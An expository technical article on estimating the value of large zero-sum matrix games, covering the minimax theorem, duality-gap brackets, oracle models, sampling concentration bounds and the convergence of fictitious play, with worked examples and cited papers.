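# Estimating the value of a zero-sum matrix game from best-response oracles and sampled payoffs

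## What is the value of a zero-sum game, and what may an algorithm ask about it?

A zero-sum game has two players, and one player's gain always equals the other's loss. When each player has a finite list of choices, a table of numbers describes the whole game. One player picks a row and the other simultaneously picks a column, and the entry where the two meet is the amount that changes hands. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, has a three-by-three table. Many of the early applications were in poker and war. Linear programming, the standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, is the same problem in another form.

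The value of such a game is the average amount that the paying player loses when both players play optimally. A computer can quickly find the exact value for a small table. When the table has a trillion entries, or more than any machine could store, an algorithm has to estimate the value from limited kinds of queries, such as requests for the payoff at one entry or for the best reply to a given way of playing. The accuracy of the estimate and the work needed to reach it depend heavily on which queries are allowed.

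### Payoffs, strategies and the minimax theorem

The game is a table G with N rows and N columns, and every entry lies between 0 and 1. The row player pays the entry to the column player, so the row player wants it small and the column player wants it large. Many papers use the opposite roles, which changes how a result is worded but not its content. Assuming entries between 0 and 1 loses no generality, because any finite table can be put into that range by subtracting its smallest entry from every cell and dividing by the spread, the difference between its largest and smallest entries. An error of 0.01 after rescaling is therefore 1% of the original spread.

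A pure strategy is a single row or column. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution p over the rows or q over the columns. If the players draw independently from p and q, the expected payoff is pᵀGq, the sum of pᵢGᵢⱼqⱼ over all cells.

Take the following game, which is small enough to solve by hand.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 1/2 |

Suppose the row player must announce a pure strategy before the column player moves. If the row player announces row 1, the column player picks column 1 and the row player loses 1. If the row player announces row 2, the column player picks column 2 and the row player loses 1/2, which is the best the row player can do. If the column player must go first instead, the row player answers column 1 with row 2 and column 2 with row 1, and loses nothing either way. The row player therefore loses 1/2 more by moving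 first than by moving second.

The handicap of moving first disappears if the players announce probabilities instead. If the row player puts 1/3 on row 1 and 2/3 on row 2, the column player gains 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 on average from column 1 and 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 from column 2, so no mixture of the columns gains more than 1/3. The table is symmetric, so a column player who puts 1/3 on column 1 and 2/3 on column 2 gains 1/3 on average whichever row the row player chooses. The row player can therefore hold the average loss to 1/3 and the column player can secure an average gain of 1/3, so the value of the game is 1/3.

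The minimax theorem states that this happens in every finite zero-sum game. In symbols,

min over p of (max over q of pᵀGq) = max over q of (min over p of pᵀGq) = v,

where v is the value. On the left the row player announces p first and the column player replies; on the right the order is reversed. The theorem goes back to von Neumann's *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928). Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, presents it as the answer to the question whether it is better to go first or second: once players may randomise, it makes no difference. He also points out that whoever moves second never needs to randomise. The payoff to a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs to its pure strategies, and an average cannot beat the best of the numbers that go into it. This small fact is why an algorithm can get by with best replies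 that are always a single row or column.

A pair of strategies (p, q) is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, the equilibria are exactly the pairs that attain the two sides of the minimax theorem. In an ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

### A bracket around the value

Any mixed strategy of the row player, good or bad, puts a ceiling on the value. If the row player commits to p, the column player's best reply earns the largest entry of the vector pᵀG, which lists the expected payoff of every column against p. The value is the lowest such ceiling over all possible p, so it cannot lie above the ceiling for this one. By the same reasoning, any q puts a floor under the value: the row player's best reply to q pays the smallest entry of Gq, and the value is the highest such floor. For every p and every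 q, then,

minᵢ (Gq)ᵢ ≤ v ≤ maxⱼ (pᵀG)ⱼ.

In the two-by-two game, suppose both players choose uniformly at random. Against the uniform p, the expected payoff is 1/2 for column 1 and 1/4 for column 2, so the ceiling is the larger value, 1/2. Against the uniform q, it is 1/2 for row 1 and 1/4 for row 2, so the floor is the smaller value, 1/4. This gives 1/4 ≤ v ≤ 1/2 without any knowledge of the equilibrium. The midpoint, 3/8, is therefore within 1/8 of v, and its actual error is 1/24.

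The width of the bracket is the duality gap, the column player's best-response payoff against p minus the row player's best-response payoff against q. The part of the gap above the expected payoff pᵀGq is what the column player could gain by switching to a best response, and the part below is what the row player could save by doing the same. Neither part can be negative, so the gap is zero exactly at an equilibrium, when neither player can improve by switching. In the uniform example the expected payoff is 3/8 and each part is 1/8, so uniform play is a 1/8-equilibrium with a gap of 1/4.

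A gap of at most ε guarantees an ε-equilibrium, but an ε-equilibrium guarantees only a gap of at most 2ε, so comparisons between papers can be off by a factor of two. Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford (2026), in *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity*, require a gap of at most ε, while Hadiji, Sachs and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Characterizing the First-order Query Complexity of Learning (Approximate) Nash Equilibria*, count a gap of 2ε as an ε-equilibrium.

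The expected payoff pᵀGq alone does not certify anything about the game's value. Suppose the row player uses the optimal strategy (1/3, 2/3) and the column player always chooses column 1. The expected payoff is 1/3, exactly the value, but the bracket runs from 0 to 1/3 because the row player could switch to row 2 and reduce the payoff to 0.

The bracket holds however p and q were chosen, whether by a careful algorithm, a heuristic with no guarantee, or guesswork. The expected payoffs of one best response to p and one to q bound the game's value from either side, so the gap between them limits how far off the answer can be. If p spreads its probability over many rows, computing a reply's payoff exactly means reading one entry for each of those rows. Sampling the rows takes fewer reads but introduces a random error, and the bracket must be widened to cover it.

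### Why not solve the linear program?

Solving a linear program gives the optimal p exactly. The unknowns are the N probabilities and a number w, and the program minimizes w while keeping the expected payoff of every column at or below w. The column player's problem is the dual linear program, so the two optima are equal by linear programming duality, which again gives the minimax theorem. As Roughgarden notes, linear programs have polynomial-time algorithms, so computing the value is a solved problem when the table fits in memory.

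But every entry of G is a coefficient of that program, so with a million strategies on each side, writing it down takes a trillion numbers. *Finding Approximate Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games via Payoff Queries* (2013) proves that when each player has k strategies, any algorithm that looks up entries one at a time, even a randomised one, needs on the order of k² look-ups to find a 1/(6k)-equilibrium. This holds even if every entry is 0 or 1. Far fewer queries can suffice only when the permitted error is larger than 1/(6k), or when the algorithm can ask for something more informative than an entry.

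Some games have payoff tables too large to write down. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky, 2017) uses one as its introductory example. A hider puts an object, such as an explosive device, in one of n boxes. Opening box i has cost cᵢ. A searcher opens the boxes in some order until the object is found, and the searcher's loss is the total cost of the boxes opened. The hider has n pure strategies and the searcher has n!, one for each order, so with 20 boxes the table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rows.

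The searcher can still find a best reply by sorting the boxes, without checking all n! rows. Suppose the hider uses box i with probability xᵢ, and compare two orders that differ only in swapping neighbouring boxes a and b. Opening a first adds cₐ to the search cost whenever the object is in b, an expected extra of x_b·cₐ. Opening b first adds an expected xₐ·c_b instead. So a should come first when xₐ/cₐ is at least x_b/c_b, and the best order sorts the boxes by xᵢ/cᵢ, highest first.

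With three boxes costing 1, 2 and 4 and hiding probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the ratios are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.05, so the searcher opens the second box, then the first, then the third, at an expected cost of 3.2. That 3.2 is a floor under the value of the game, by the inequality above. The hider can do better. Hellerstein and colleagues report that the optimal hiding strategy makes each box's probability proportional to its cost. All the ratios are then equal, every one of the six search orders costs 5 on average, and 5 is the value. (Dividing by the total cost, 7, brings these payoffs into the range from 0 to 1.)

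### What an algorithm may ask

Computer scientists use oracles to describe limited access to a table. An oracle is a procedure that answers one type of request, and the algorithm cannot see how it works. Three types matter here.

A payoff query submits a row and a column and returns the entry where they meet. Some papers confusingly call this a value oracle, although it returns one entry and not the value of the game. A sampled payoff is similar, but the row and column are drawn from given mixed strategies, or the entry has noise added. A payoff query gives the exact entry in one cell and no information about the other N² − 1, so finding the best column against even one known row takes N queries if the table has no structure to exploit.

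A best-response oracle finds a best pure reply to a mixed strategy in one step. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, define one for each player. The input is the opponent's mixed strategy, written as a list of the pure strategies with positive probability and their probabilities. The output is the index of a best pure reply, with ties broken arbitrarily. Listing only the strategies with positive probability keeps the input short when a mixed strategy is built from a few hundred past moves, whereas writing out all N probabilities would take N steps.

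A best-response oracle returns an index, not a payoff, so each reply carries at most log₂N bits, about 20 for a million strategies. Halving every entry in the two-by-two game leaves every best response unchanged but lowers the value from 1/3 to 1/6. No algorithm can therefore estimate the value without reading some payoffs. It can, however, use best responses to locate the optimal strategies. In the two-by-two game, the column player's best response is column 1 when p puts more than 1/3 on row 1, and column 2 when it puts less. A binary search with ten calls locates the optimal probability to within a thousandth without reading any entries.

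The third kind of access, the matrix-vector query, is far stronger. Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford (2025), in *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products*, define it as a request that submits mixed strategies p and q and returns the vectors Gq and pᵀG, which are the expected payoffs of all N rows against q and of all N columns against p. The smallest entry of Gq and the largest entry of pᵀG are the two ends of the bracket, so a single query yields a certified interval. The table below shows what each request returns in the two-by-two game.

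| Request | Submitted | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff query | row 1, column 1 | 1 |
| Sampled payoff | uniform p, uniform q | 1, 0, 0 or 1/2, with equal chances |
| Best response of the column player | uniform p | "column 1" |
| Matrix-vector query | uniform p, uniform q | (1/2, 1/4) for the rows, (1/2, 1/4) for the columns |

Hadiji and colleagues observe that a matrix-vector query gives strictly more information than either of the other two. They also prove that N such queries are enough to recover any table, since submitting column j as a pure strategy returns column j, and that the worst case requires all N. If the entries come from a known countable set, one query is enough. For example, suppose every entry is 0 or 1 and p puts probabilities proportional to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down the rows. The payoff of each column, suitably scaled, is then a binary fraction whose digits are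 that column's entries from top to bottom. This method is impractical because it needs unlimited precision, but it shows how much information one exact vector can carry, and why a limit proved for best-response oracles does not automatically apply to matrix-vector queries.

### Rounds, queries and running time

Most methods for estimating a game's value simulate repeated play, with each player adjusting to what the other has done. The work they do can be measured in rounds, queries or running time. Rounds are the steps of repeated play. Queries are calls to an oracle, which must be specified when giving a query count. Running time covers every elementary operation, including the bookkeeping between calls.

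One of the three can fall while another rises. Roughgarden describes a method in which players choose strategies at random, favouring those that have done well so far. It reaches an ε-equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to log N/ε², so going from a million strategies to a trillion only doubles the number of rounds. But in every round, each player updates a weight for each of their N strategies, which takes about N payoff queries. Hazan and Koren's method, which uses best-response oracles, needs far more rounds, on the order of √N/ε², but does only a small amount of work in each.

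For N = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first method takes 100 rounds and 100 million steps, while the second takes 100,000 rounds and 100,000 steps. The constant in Hazan and Koren's proof is large enough to cancel the second method's advantage in steps at this size, but its running time grows more slowly. Multiplying N by 100 multiplies the first method's running time by 100 and the second's by 10. The first method still takes fewer rounds at any N.

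Query counts can also understate the work an algorithm does, because they leave out computation between calls. After N matrix-vector queries, an algorithm has the whole table and can solve the linear program without adding to the count. Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford state that their savings in matrix-vector queries do not immediately give a faster running time. Each query on a table without special structure takes about 2N² multiplications.

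Running time depends on how long an oracle call takes. Hazan and Koren count each call as one step, whatever the input. This undercounts the work in the box game, but it is reasonable there because a call only requires sorting n numbers, while the game has n! rows. It is unreasonable for an unstructured table, where finding a best reply to a strategy that mixes s columns takes about sN look-ups. A method that makes √N calls then spends more than N steps on the oracle alone.

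## How many sampled payoffs does it take to bracket the value?

The payoffs of two best replies, one to p and one to q, bracket the value. Even when p is spread over a million rows, about a thousand samples are enough to estimate such a payoff to within a small error with high probability. The number of samples needed depends mostly on whether the algorithm chooses which payoffs to estimate before it draws the samples.

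### The payoff of one fixed pair

Take a fixed p and q, and let the algorithm collect n sampled payoffs from them, with independent draws. Each reading lies between 0 and 1 and has expectation pᵀGq, so the average of the readings estimates pᵀGq. Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963, limits how far the average can stray:

P(|average − pᵀGq| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability δ gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). An error of 0.05 with a failure probability of 0.01 takes 1,060 samples. The count does not depend on N, so it is the same for rock-paper-scissors and for a table with a trillion entries. If only errors in one direction matter, the factor 2 in front of the exponential disappears.

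Improving accuracy generally takes more samples than improving confidence. Cutting the failure probability from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand raises the number of sampled payoffs needed from 1,060 to 1,981. Halving the error while keeping the failure probability at one in a hundred raises it from 1,060 to 4,239.

The 1/ε² comes from the exponent in the proof's probability bound. Let Xₜ be the t-th sampled payoff minus its mean, and let s > 0. If the sum of the Xₜ is at least nε, then exp(s·ΣXₜ) is at least exp(snε), and by Markov's inequality this has probability at most exp(−snε) times the expectation of exp(s·ΣXₜ). Because the draws are independent, that expectation is a product of n expectations, each at most exp(s²/8) because Xₜ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1. The bound is therefore exp(n(s²/8 − sε)), which is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²).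 Doubling it covers errors in the other direction. The exponent is of constant size only when n is on the order of 1/ε². The standard deviation gives the same rate, since an average of n independent payoffs has standard deviation at most 1/(2√n), and making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples.

### All N replies at once

Computing a ceiling on the value requires the largest of the N column payoffs against p. Without an oracle to identify the column with that payoff, the algorithm can estimate all N payoffs from one sample by drawing k rows from p and reading each in full. The average of column j over the sampled rows estimates column j's payoff against p.

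By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the N column averages is off by ε or more is at most the sum of the probabilities for each column, which is at most 2N·exp(−2kε²). The errors need not be independent, so it doesn't matter that the columns share the same sampled rows. Sampling k = ln(2N/δ)/(2ε²) rows brings the bound down to δ. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give the general form of this bound, for the averages of any finite collection of functions on one sample.

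With a million columns, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, k is 3,823, only 3.6 times as many draws as one column needs. Those 3,823 full rows contain 3.8 billion entries to read, though that is under 0.4% of the table.

No deterministic method can match this by look-ups alone. *Finding Approximate Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games via Payoff Queries* proves that a deterministic algorithm needs on the order of N² look-ups to find an ε-equilibrium for any constant ε below 1/2, and credits Goldberg and Roth with a randomised method that needs on the order of N·log N/ε². The proof uses an adversary who fills in the table as the algorithm reads it, and the same idea works for the value. The adversary answers 1 to the first N/10 look-ups in each column and 0 to any later ones. An algorithm that stops before reading a tenth of the table leaves some column in which it has seen only 1s. The adversary can fill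 the rest of that column with 1s, which makes the value 1, or put 0 in every unread cell of the table, which makes the value at most 0.1 because the row player can play uniformly. The algorithm has seen the same answers in both cases. Random sampling avoids this problem because the adversary cannot predict which rows the algorithm will read.

### Good strategies that use few rows

The union bound also shows that the row player always has a strategy within ε of optimal that uses only O(log N/ε²) rows. Let p* be an optimal strategy for the row player, so that no column earns more than v against it. Draw k rows independently from p*, and let the row player choose uniformly among the draws, counting repeats. Any one column's average over the draws reaches v + ε with probability at most exp(−2kε²), so the expected number of columns that reach it is at most N·exp(−2kε²). This is less than 1 once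 k exceeds ln N/(2ε²), so at least one set of k draws keeps every column below v + ε.

Lipton and Young published this argument in 1994 in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, and Althöfer obtained the result independently. At ε = 0.05, it gives a uniform mix over 2,764 rows for N = 1,000,000 columns and 5,527 rows for a trillion columns. The bound depends on the opponent's number of strategies, not on the number of rows. The theorem doesn't help in small games, because at ε = 0.05 the bound exceeds N until N reaches about 1,460.

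Lipton recalled in *when min max is wrong* (2009) that the theorem came from a problem in complexity theory, not game theory, in which he and Young needed to write down strategies of exponential length. A list of 2,764 row numbers at 20 bits each fits in 7 kilobytes, and anyone with a best-response oracle can check the upper bound it gives on the value. In *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues use such lists to turn a question about mixed strategies into one about single moves in a larger game, where each pure strategy is a multiset of the original ones. If the original value is clearly above a threshold, one multiset of columns beats the threshold against every row.

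The proof shows that a good small mix exists but does not find one. Its draws come from p*, and an algorithm that could draw from p* would already have solved the row player's problem. Trying every candidate is infeasible, since there are more than 10⁸⁰⁰⁰ ways to pick 2,764 rows from a million with repeats. An algorithm that holds the whole table can find p* by linear programming and then compress it. Kalyanaraman and Umans (2007), in *Algorithms for Playing Games with Limited Randomness*, do this without random choices. Their running time is a polynomial in the table's size, raised to the power 1/ε², which is 400 at ε = 0.05. *Computing sparse approximations deterministically* (1996) gives a method whose running time is polynomial in both the table's size and 1/ε. Both methods are useful for storing or playing a strategy, but neither reduces the work of estimating the value. Repeated play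 can build a small mix without knowing p*, as the section on weighted random play explains.

The logarithm cannot be removed. Suppose the row player has m rows, with m even, and there is one column for each set of m/2 rows. The row player loses 1 to the column player if the chosen row is in the chosen column's set, and 0 otherwise. Uniform play by either side gives an expected payoff of 1/2, so the value is 1/2. But if the row player mixes m/2 rows or fewer, some column's set contains all of them, and the column player wins 1 by choosing it. To guarantee an expected loss below 1, the row player therefore needs more than m/2 rows. The number of columns N is less than 2^m, so this is more than ½·log₂N rows. With m = 20 there are 184,756 columns, and the row player needs at least 11 rows. This example does not show that the factor 1/ε² is necessary.

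### When play depends on earlier samples

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent draws, but the draws in repeated play are not independent. In round t, the players draw a row iₜ from pₜ and a column jₜ from qₜ, and both pₜ and qₜ depend on earlier rounds.

The inequality can fail badly when the rounds are dependent. For example, a column gives a payoff of 1 against row 1 and 0 against row 2, and the row player picks one of these rows by a fair coin toss and plays it in every round. Each round's payoff has expectation 1/2, but the average over a thousand rounds is either 0 or 1, so it always misses 1/2 by more than 0.05. Applying the inequality as if the rounds were independent would bound the chance of a miss of 0.05 or more at about 1.3%.

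The solution is to compare each payoff with its expectation given the past, using the difference Dₜ = G(iₜ, jₜ) − pₜᵀGqₜ. Since pₜ and qₜ are fixed when round t begins, Dₜ has mean zero given the past. The running total of the Dₜ is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value, given the past, is its current value. In the coin example, D₁ is 1/2 or −1/2 and every later Dₜ is 0, so the average of the Dₜ tends to 0.

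Hoeffding's proof then needs only one change. Independence was what allowed the expectation of the product to split into n factors. For a martingale, fix everything up to round T − 1 and take the expectation over the last round alone. That factor is still at most exp(s²/8), because D_T lies in an interval of length 1 whose ends the past determines. Remove the factor, move back one round and repeat. The result is the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality,

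P(D₁ + … + D_T ≥ Tε) ≤ exp(−2Tε²),

with the same exponent as before. The version in many textbooks assumes only that each Dₜ lies between −1 and 1. Its exponent is −Tε²/2, so it requires four times as many rounds.

*Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games* (Dziwoki and Horčík, 2025) uses a bound of this type for a player whose random moves depend on the opponent's earlier ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the randomness adds at most √((T/2)·ln(1/δ)) to the player's regret over T rounds. For 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, this is 152, or 0.015 per round, regardless of the number of strategies N. The paper's full bound also has terms that grow with N, but these come from learning which strategy is good.

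### Choosing a reply and measuring it on the same sample

Neither inequality accounts for choosing a column because it did well in the sample. In a table of 0s and 1s where exactly half the entries of every column are 1, at random positions, every column pays exactly 1/2 against a uniform p. Among a million such columns, the one with the highest average on 100 sampled rows typically has a 1 in about 74 of them, so its estimated payoff is about 0.74. On another 100 sampled rows, the same column averages about 0.5. The search favours columns that happened to do well on the sampled rows, and this selection bias can't be detected from those rows alone.

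The inflated number may be higher than necessary, but it is still safe to use as a ceiling on the value. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample average of the best reply to p is unlikely to fall far below its true payoff, and the highest sample average is at least as large. So the highest average plus a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2k)) is a ceiling with confidence 1 − δ, even though the algorithm searched through N columns. The union bound is needed only to limit how much too high this ceiling may be.

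An algorithm that estimates ceilings for many candidate strategies p and reports the lowest may report a ceiling below the value. With 1,000 candidates and a 1% chance that each estimate is too low, ten estimates are expected to be too low, and taking the minimum tends to select one of them.

A fresh sample, drawn after the choice, removes the bias in both cases. The new draws are independent of everything that led to the choice, so Hoeffding's inequality applies without a correction for the number of candidates. But the fresh average estimates only the chosen column's payoff, and it gives an upper bound on v only if that column is a best reply to p, which an exact best-response oracle guarantees. A column that looked best on an earlier sample may have a lower expected payoff than the true best reply, and its fresh average could even fall below v.

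### A bracket with stated confidence

If the best-response oracles are exact, the following procedure produces an interval that contains v with probability at least 1 − δ. The margin t allows for sampling error.

1. Settle on p and q, by any method, and stop changing them.
2. Ask the oracles for a best column j against p and a best row i against q.
3. Draw k = ln(2/δ)/(2t²) new rows from p, read their entries in column j, and call the average U. Draw k new columns from q, read their entries in row i, and call the average L.
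4. Report the interval from L − t to U + t.

Column j's true payoff against p is at least v, and U falls short of that payoff by t or more with probability at most δ/2. The same bound holds for L in the other direction, so by the union bound both ends are correct with probability at least 1 − δ. With t = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, each end takes 1,060 reads, so the bracket takes 2,120 reads and two oracle calls for a game of any size. If p mixes fewer than k rows, reading all of them takes fewer reads and gives the ceiling exactly. Without an oracle, the algorithm has to read the sampled rows and columns in full, and the number of reads is proportional to N.

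The average width of the interval is the duality gap plus 2t. Uniform play in the two-by-two game of the previous section has a gap of 1/4, so the interval runs from about 0.20 to about 0.55. Reducing the gap takes better strategies, and reducing t takes more samples. An average width of 0.05, split equally between the gap and 2t, requires t = 0.0125 and 16,955 reads at each end.

Many algorithms compute a bracket repeatedly and stop when it is narrow enough. Each check can fail, so the total failure probability has to be divided among the checks. If 100 checks share δ = 0.01 equally, the number of sampled payoffs needed for each end of the bracket rises from 1,060 to 1,981.

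### Noisy simulators and small variances

In some games, the payoff of a row against a column comes from a simulator instead of a table, for example a simulator of an advertising auction or a real-time strategy game, and two runs of the same match-up can give different results. The procedure above still works without extra samples. Drawing a row from p and simulating it once against column j gives a number whose expectation is p's expected payoff against that column. If that number always lies between 0 and 1, 1,060 runs are again enough by Hoeffding's inequality.

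Researchers who want the whole table, usually to find all the equilibria, need many more runs because every cell needs its own average. Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022) show in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* that if every estimated entry is within ε of the truth, the estimated value is too. For a 30-by-30 game with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the 900 cells give 2,421 runs per cell, or about 2.2 million in total.

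Hoeffding's inequality in effect assumes the largest possible variance, which is 1/4 for payoffs between 0 and 1. Bennett's inequality uses the actual variance σ². For M cells, Cousins and colleagues derive from it a sufficient number of runs per cell,

2·ln(2M/δ)·(1/(3ε) + σ²/ε²).

Bennett's inequality saves many runs only when the variance σ² is small. The variance multiplies 1/ε² in the number of runs, while the range of the payoffs contributes only a term in 1/ε. The 30-by-30 game needs 259 runs per cell if σ² is 0.01, about a ninth as many as with Hoeffding's inequality, but 2,582 if σ² is 1/4, slightly more than with Hoeffding's. A mixed strategy can create a large variance even when the table has no noise. In the two-by-two game, the payoff of the optimal p against column 1 is 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 2/9, so Bennett's inequality would not help.

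In practice the variance is unknown and has to be estimated as well. Inserting the worst case does not work: *What Are the Odds?* (2024) shows that Bennett's inequality then gives wider intervals than Hoeffding's at every confidence level anyone would use. Maurer and Pontil instead use the sample variance V of the n readings. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean exceeds the average by at most

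√(2V·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

For n = 1,060, V = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.022, compared with 0.047 from the one-sided Hoeffding bound. More than half of the 0.022 comes from the second term, which accounts for the variance being unknown and shrinks quickly as n grows.

Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, tested such bounds on randomly generated games. They scaled payoffs to between −10 and 10 and added uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5. Their baseline sampled every cell equally, with enough runs for Hoeffding's inequality to guarantee an error of at most 0.125. Their alternative sampled in growing batches and, after each batch, dropped any strategy that the data showed to be worse than another whatever the opponent did. The table gives average total samples, in millions, for zero-sum games.

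| Strategies per player | Equal sampling | Dropping strategies, Hoeffding | Dropping strategies, Bennett |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 2.54 | 2.68 | 2.42 |
| 20 | 11.71 | 8.29 | 7.08 |
| 30 | 28.41 | 16.91 | 13.83 |

At 30 strategies, the variance-sensitive version used about half as many samples as the baseline. Its final guaranteed error rounded to 0.00, compared with 0.08 for the Hoeffding version. In the smallest games there was little to drop, and the extra batches added more samples than they saved.

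Dropping strategies early also weakens the guarantee. Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald (2022), in *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, found a counterexample to part of the 2020 paper's claims about a related rule for pure equilibria. An exact equilibrium of the estimated game is still an approximate equilibrium of the true game, but the guarantee does not cover approximate equilibria of the estimated game. They note that the rule behind the zero-sum counts above has the same restriction. One of their replacement rules covers approximate mixed equilibria. In some of their experiments, the new methods needed up to 50% fewer simulator runs than a method that stops sampling a cell only once its estimate is accurate enough.

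## How fast do players who always best-respond to past play reach the value?

The bracket procedure needs mixed strategies p and q, and the bracket is narrow only if both are good. The oldest way to find them is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in a 1949 RAND Corporation report and a 1951 paper. Two players play the game repeatedly, and in every round each player treats the frequencies of the opponent's past moves as a mixed strategy and plays a best pure reply to it. The two players' frequencies serve as p and q.

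### The method on a small game

1. In round 1, each player picks any pure strategy.
2. After t rounds, p gives each row the share of rounds in which the row player used it, and q does the same for the columns.
3. In round t + 1, the row player plays a best reply to q and, at the same moment, the column player plays a best reply to p.

A program can run this by keeping a running total of what each column would have earned against the rows played so far, and of what each row would have cost against the columns played so far. The column player picks the column with the largest total, and the row player picks the row with the smallest. Dividing those two totals by t gives the upper and lower ends of the bracket. Updating the totals takes 2N payoff queries a round, for one full row and one full column. With best-response oracles, a round takes two calls instead.

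The two-by-two game from the first section has payoff 1 at row 1 and column 1, 1/2 at row 2 and column 2, and 0 elsewhere. Its value is 1/3. Both players start with their first strategy and break ties in favor of the lower-numbered one. After round 1, the column totals are 1 and 0, and so are the row totals. The row player, who wants a low payoff, therefore switches to row 2, and the column player stays with column 1.

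| Round | Row, column played | Column totals | Row totals | Ceiling | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 0.5 | 2, 0 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 2, 1 | 1, 1.5 | 4, 0 | 0.375 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | 4, 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 2, 2 | 1, 3.5 | 4, 2 | 0.438 | 0.250 |
| 12 | 2, 2 | 1, 5.5 | 4, 4 | 0.458 | 0.333 |
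| 28 | 2, 1 | 9, 9.5 | 15, 6.5 | 0.339 | 0.232 |
| 100 | 1, 2 | 30, 35 | 31, 34.5 | 0.350 | 0.310 |

The bounds do not improve steadily. The ceiling is exact in round 3 and then gets worse for nine rounds. Every ceiling and floor is valid whenever it appears, so a program should keep the lowest ceiling and the highest floor so far. Here they meet at 1/3 in round 12, which settles the value exactly, but only by luck. The UCLA lecture notes *Approximating the Solution* solve another two-by-two game in four rounds and warn the reader not to expect it again.

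The notes also work through a three-by-three game with payoffs from −2 to 6 and a value of 0.5. The players move in turn, which the notes describe as faster than moving simultaneously. After 15 rounds, the best floor is 0.385 and the best ceiling is 0.5, a gap of about 1.4% of the payoff range. The floor reaches 0.484 at round 91.

Fictitious play can compute a game's value, but it is a poor strategy against an opponent who knows about it. In one of the UCLA exercises, the column player collects √2 if both players choose 1, 1 if both choose 2, and nothing otherwise. A row player who follows Brown's rule is predictable, so the column player can match every choice and earn about 1.17 a round on average, twice the game's value. Against an arbitrary opponent, the regret of Brown's rule can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, where regret is how much worse a player did than the best single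 pure strategy would have done in hindsight. (Adding random noise to the totals fixes this, as the section on the √N lower bound explains.) Any guarantee for fictitious play has to rely on both players following the rule.

### Why the bracket closes

After t rounds, let the total gap be the largest column total minus the smallest row total, which is t times the duality gap. The total gap never falls. If row i has the smallest row total and column j has the largest column total, the players choose i and j next. This adds the entry Gᵢⱼ to both totals, so their difference stays the same. Other rows and columns can only make the total gap larger. The duality gap therefore shrinks only if the total gap grows more slowly than t.

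Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that play converges to the value in every finite zero-sum game when both players always best-respond to past play, whatever their starting moves and however they break ties. Her proof works by induction, removing one row or column at a time. It divides play into blocks of s rounds, where s is large enough for every game with one row or column removed to reach a gap of ε/2.

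- Some row or column is never a best reply during the block. Play then runs as in a smaller game, and the total gap rises by at most about (ε/2)·s.
- Every row and column is a best reply at some point. Since a total changes by at most 1 per round, all the column totals end the block within s of one another, and so do all the row totals. The column totals weighted by q and the row totals weighted by p both average t·pᵀGq, so the largest column total and the smallest row total are each within s of that number. The total gap is at most 2s, whatever happened earlier.

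After t rounds the total gap is at most about 2s + (ε/2)·t, which is below εt after roughly 4/ε blocks. Each strategy removed multiplies the number of rounds by a factor proportional to 1/ε, and reducing an m-by-n game to a single cell takes m + n − 2 removals. In 1958 Harold Shapiro derived the resulting bound on the duality gap, which is t^(−1/(m+n−2)) times a constant that depends on the game. The rate is t^(−1/2) for a two-by-two game and t^(−1/18) for a ten-by-ten game. With a constant of 1, the ten-by-ten bound would guarantee a gap of 0.01 only after 10³⁶ rounds.

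By Robinson's theorem, p and q approach the set of equilibrium strategies, but they need not converge to a single point. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) shows that in some games they never do. One of these games has three rows, with payoffs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/4, 1/4). The value is 1/4, and any q that puts between 1/4 and 3/4 on column 1 is optimal for the column player. While q is strictly inside that range, the row player's only best reply is row 3, which adds the same amount to both column totals. The column with the larger total therefore keeps its lead, and the column player keeps choosing it until q leaves the range again. Moon proves that this happens under every tie-breaking rule if a player's optimal strategies fill a region of positive size, all of them use every pure strategy, no strategy of either player is strictly dominated, and the player's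 mix starts outside the region.

A program that stops only when the strategies stop changing may therefore run forever. The width of the bracket is a safe stopping test because it goes to zero in every game.
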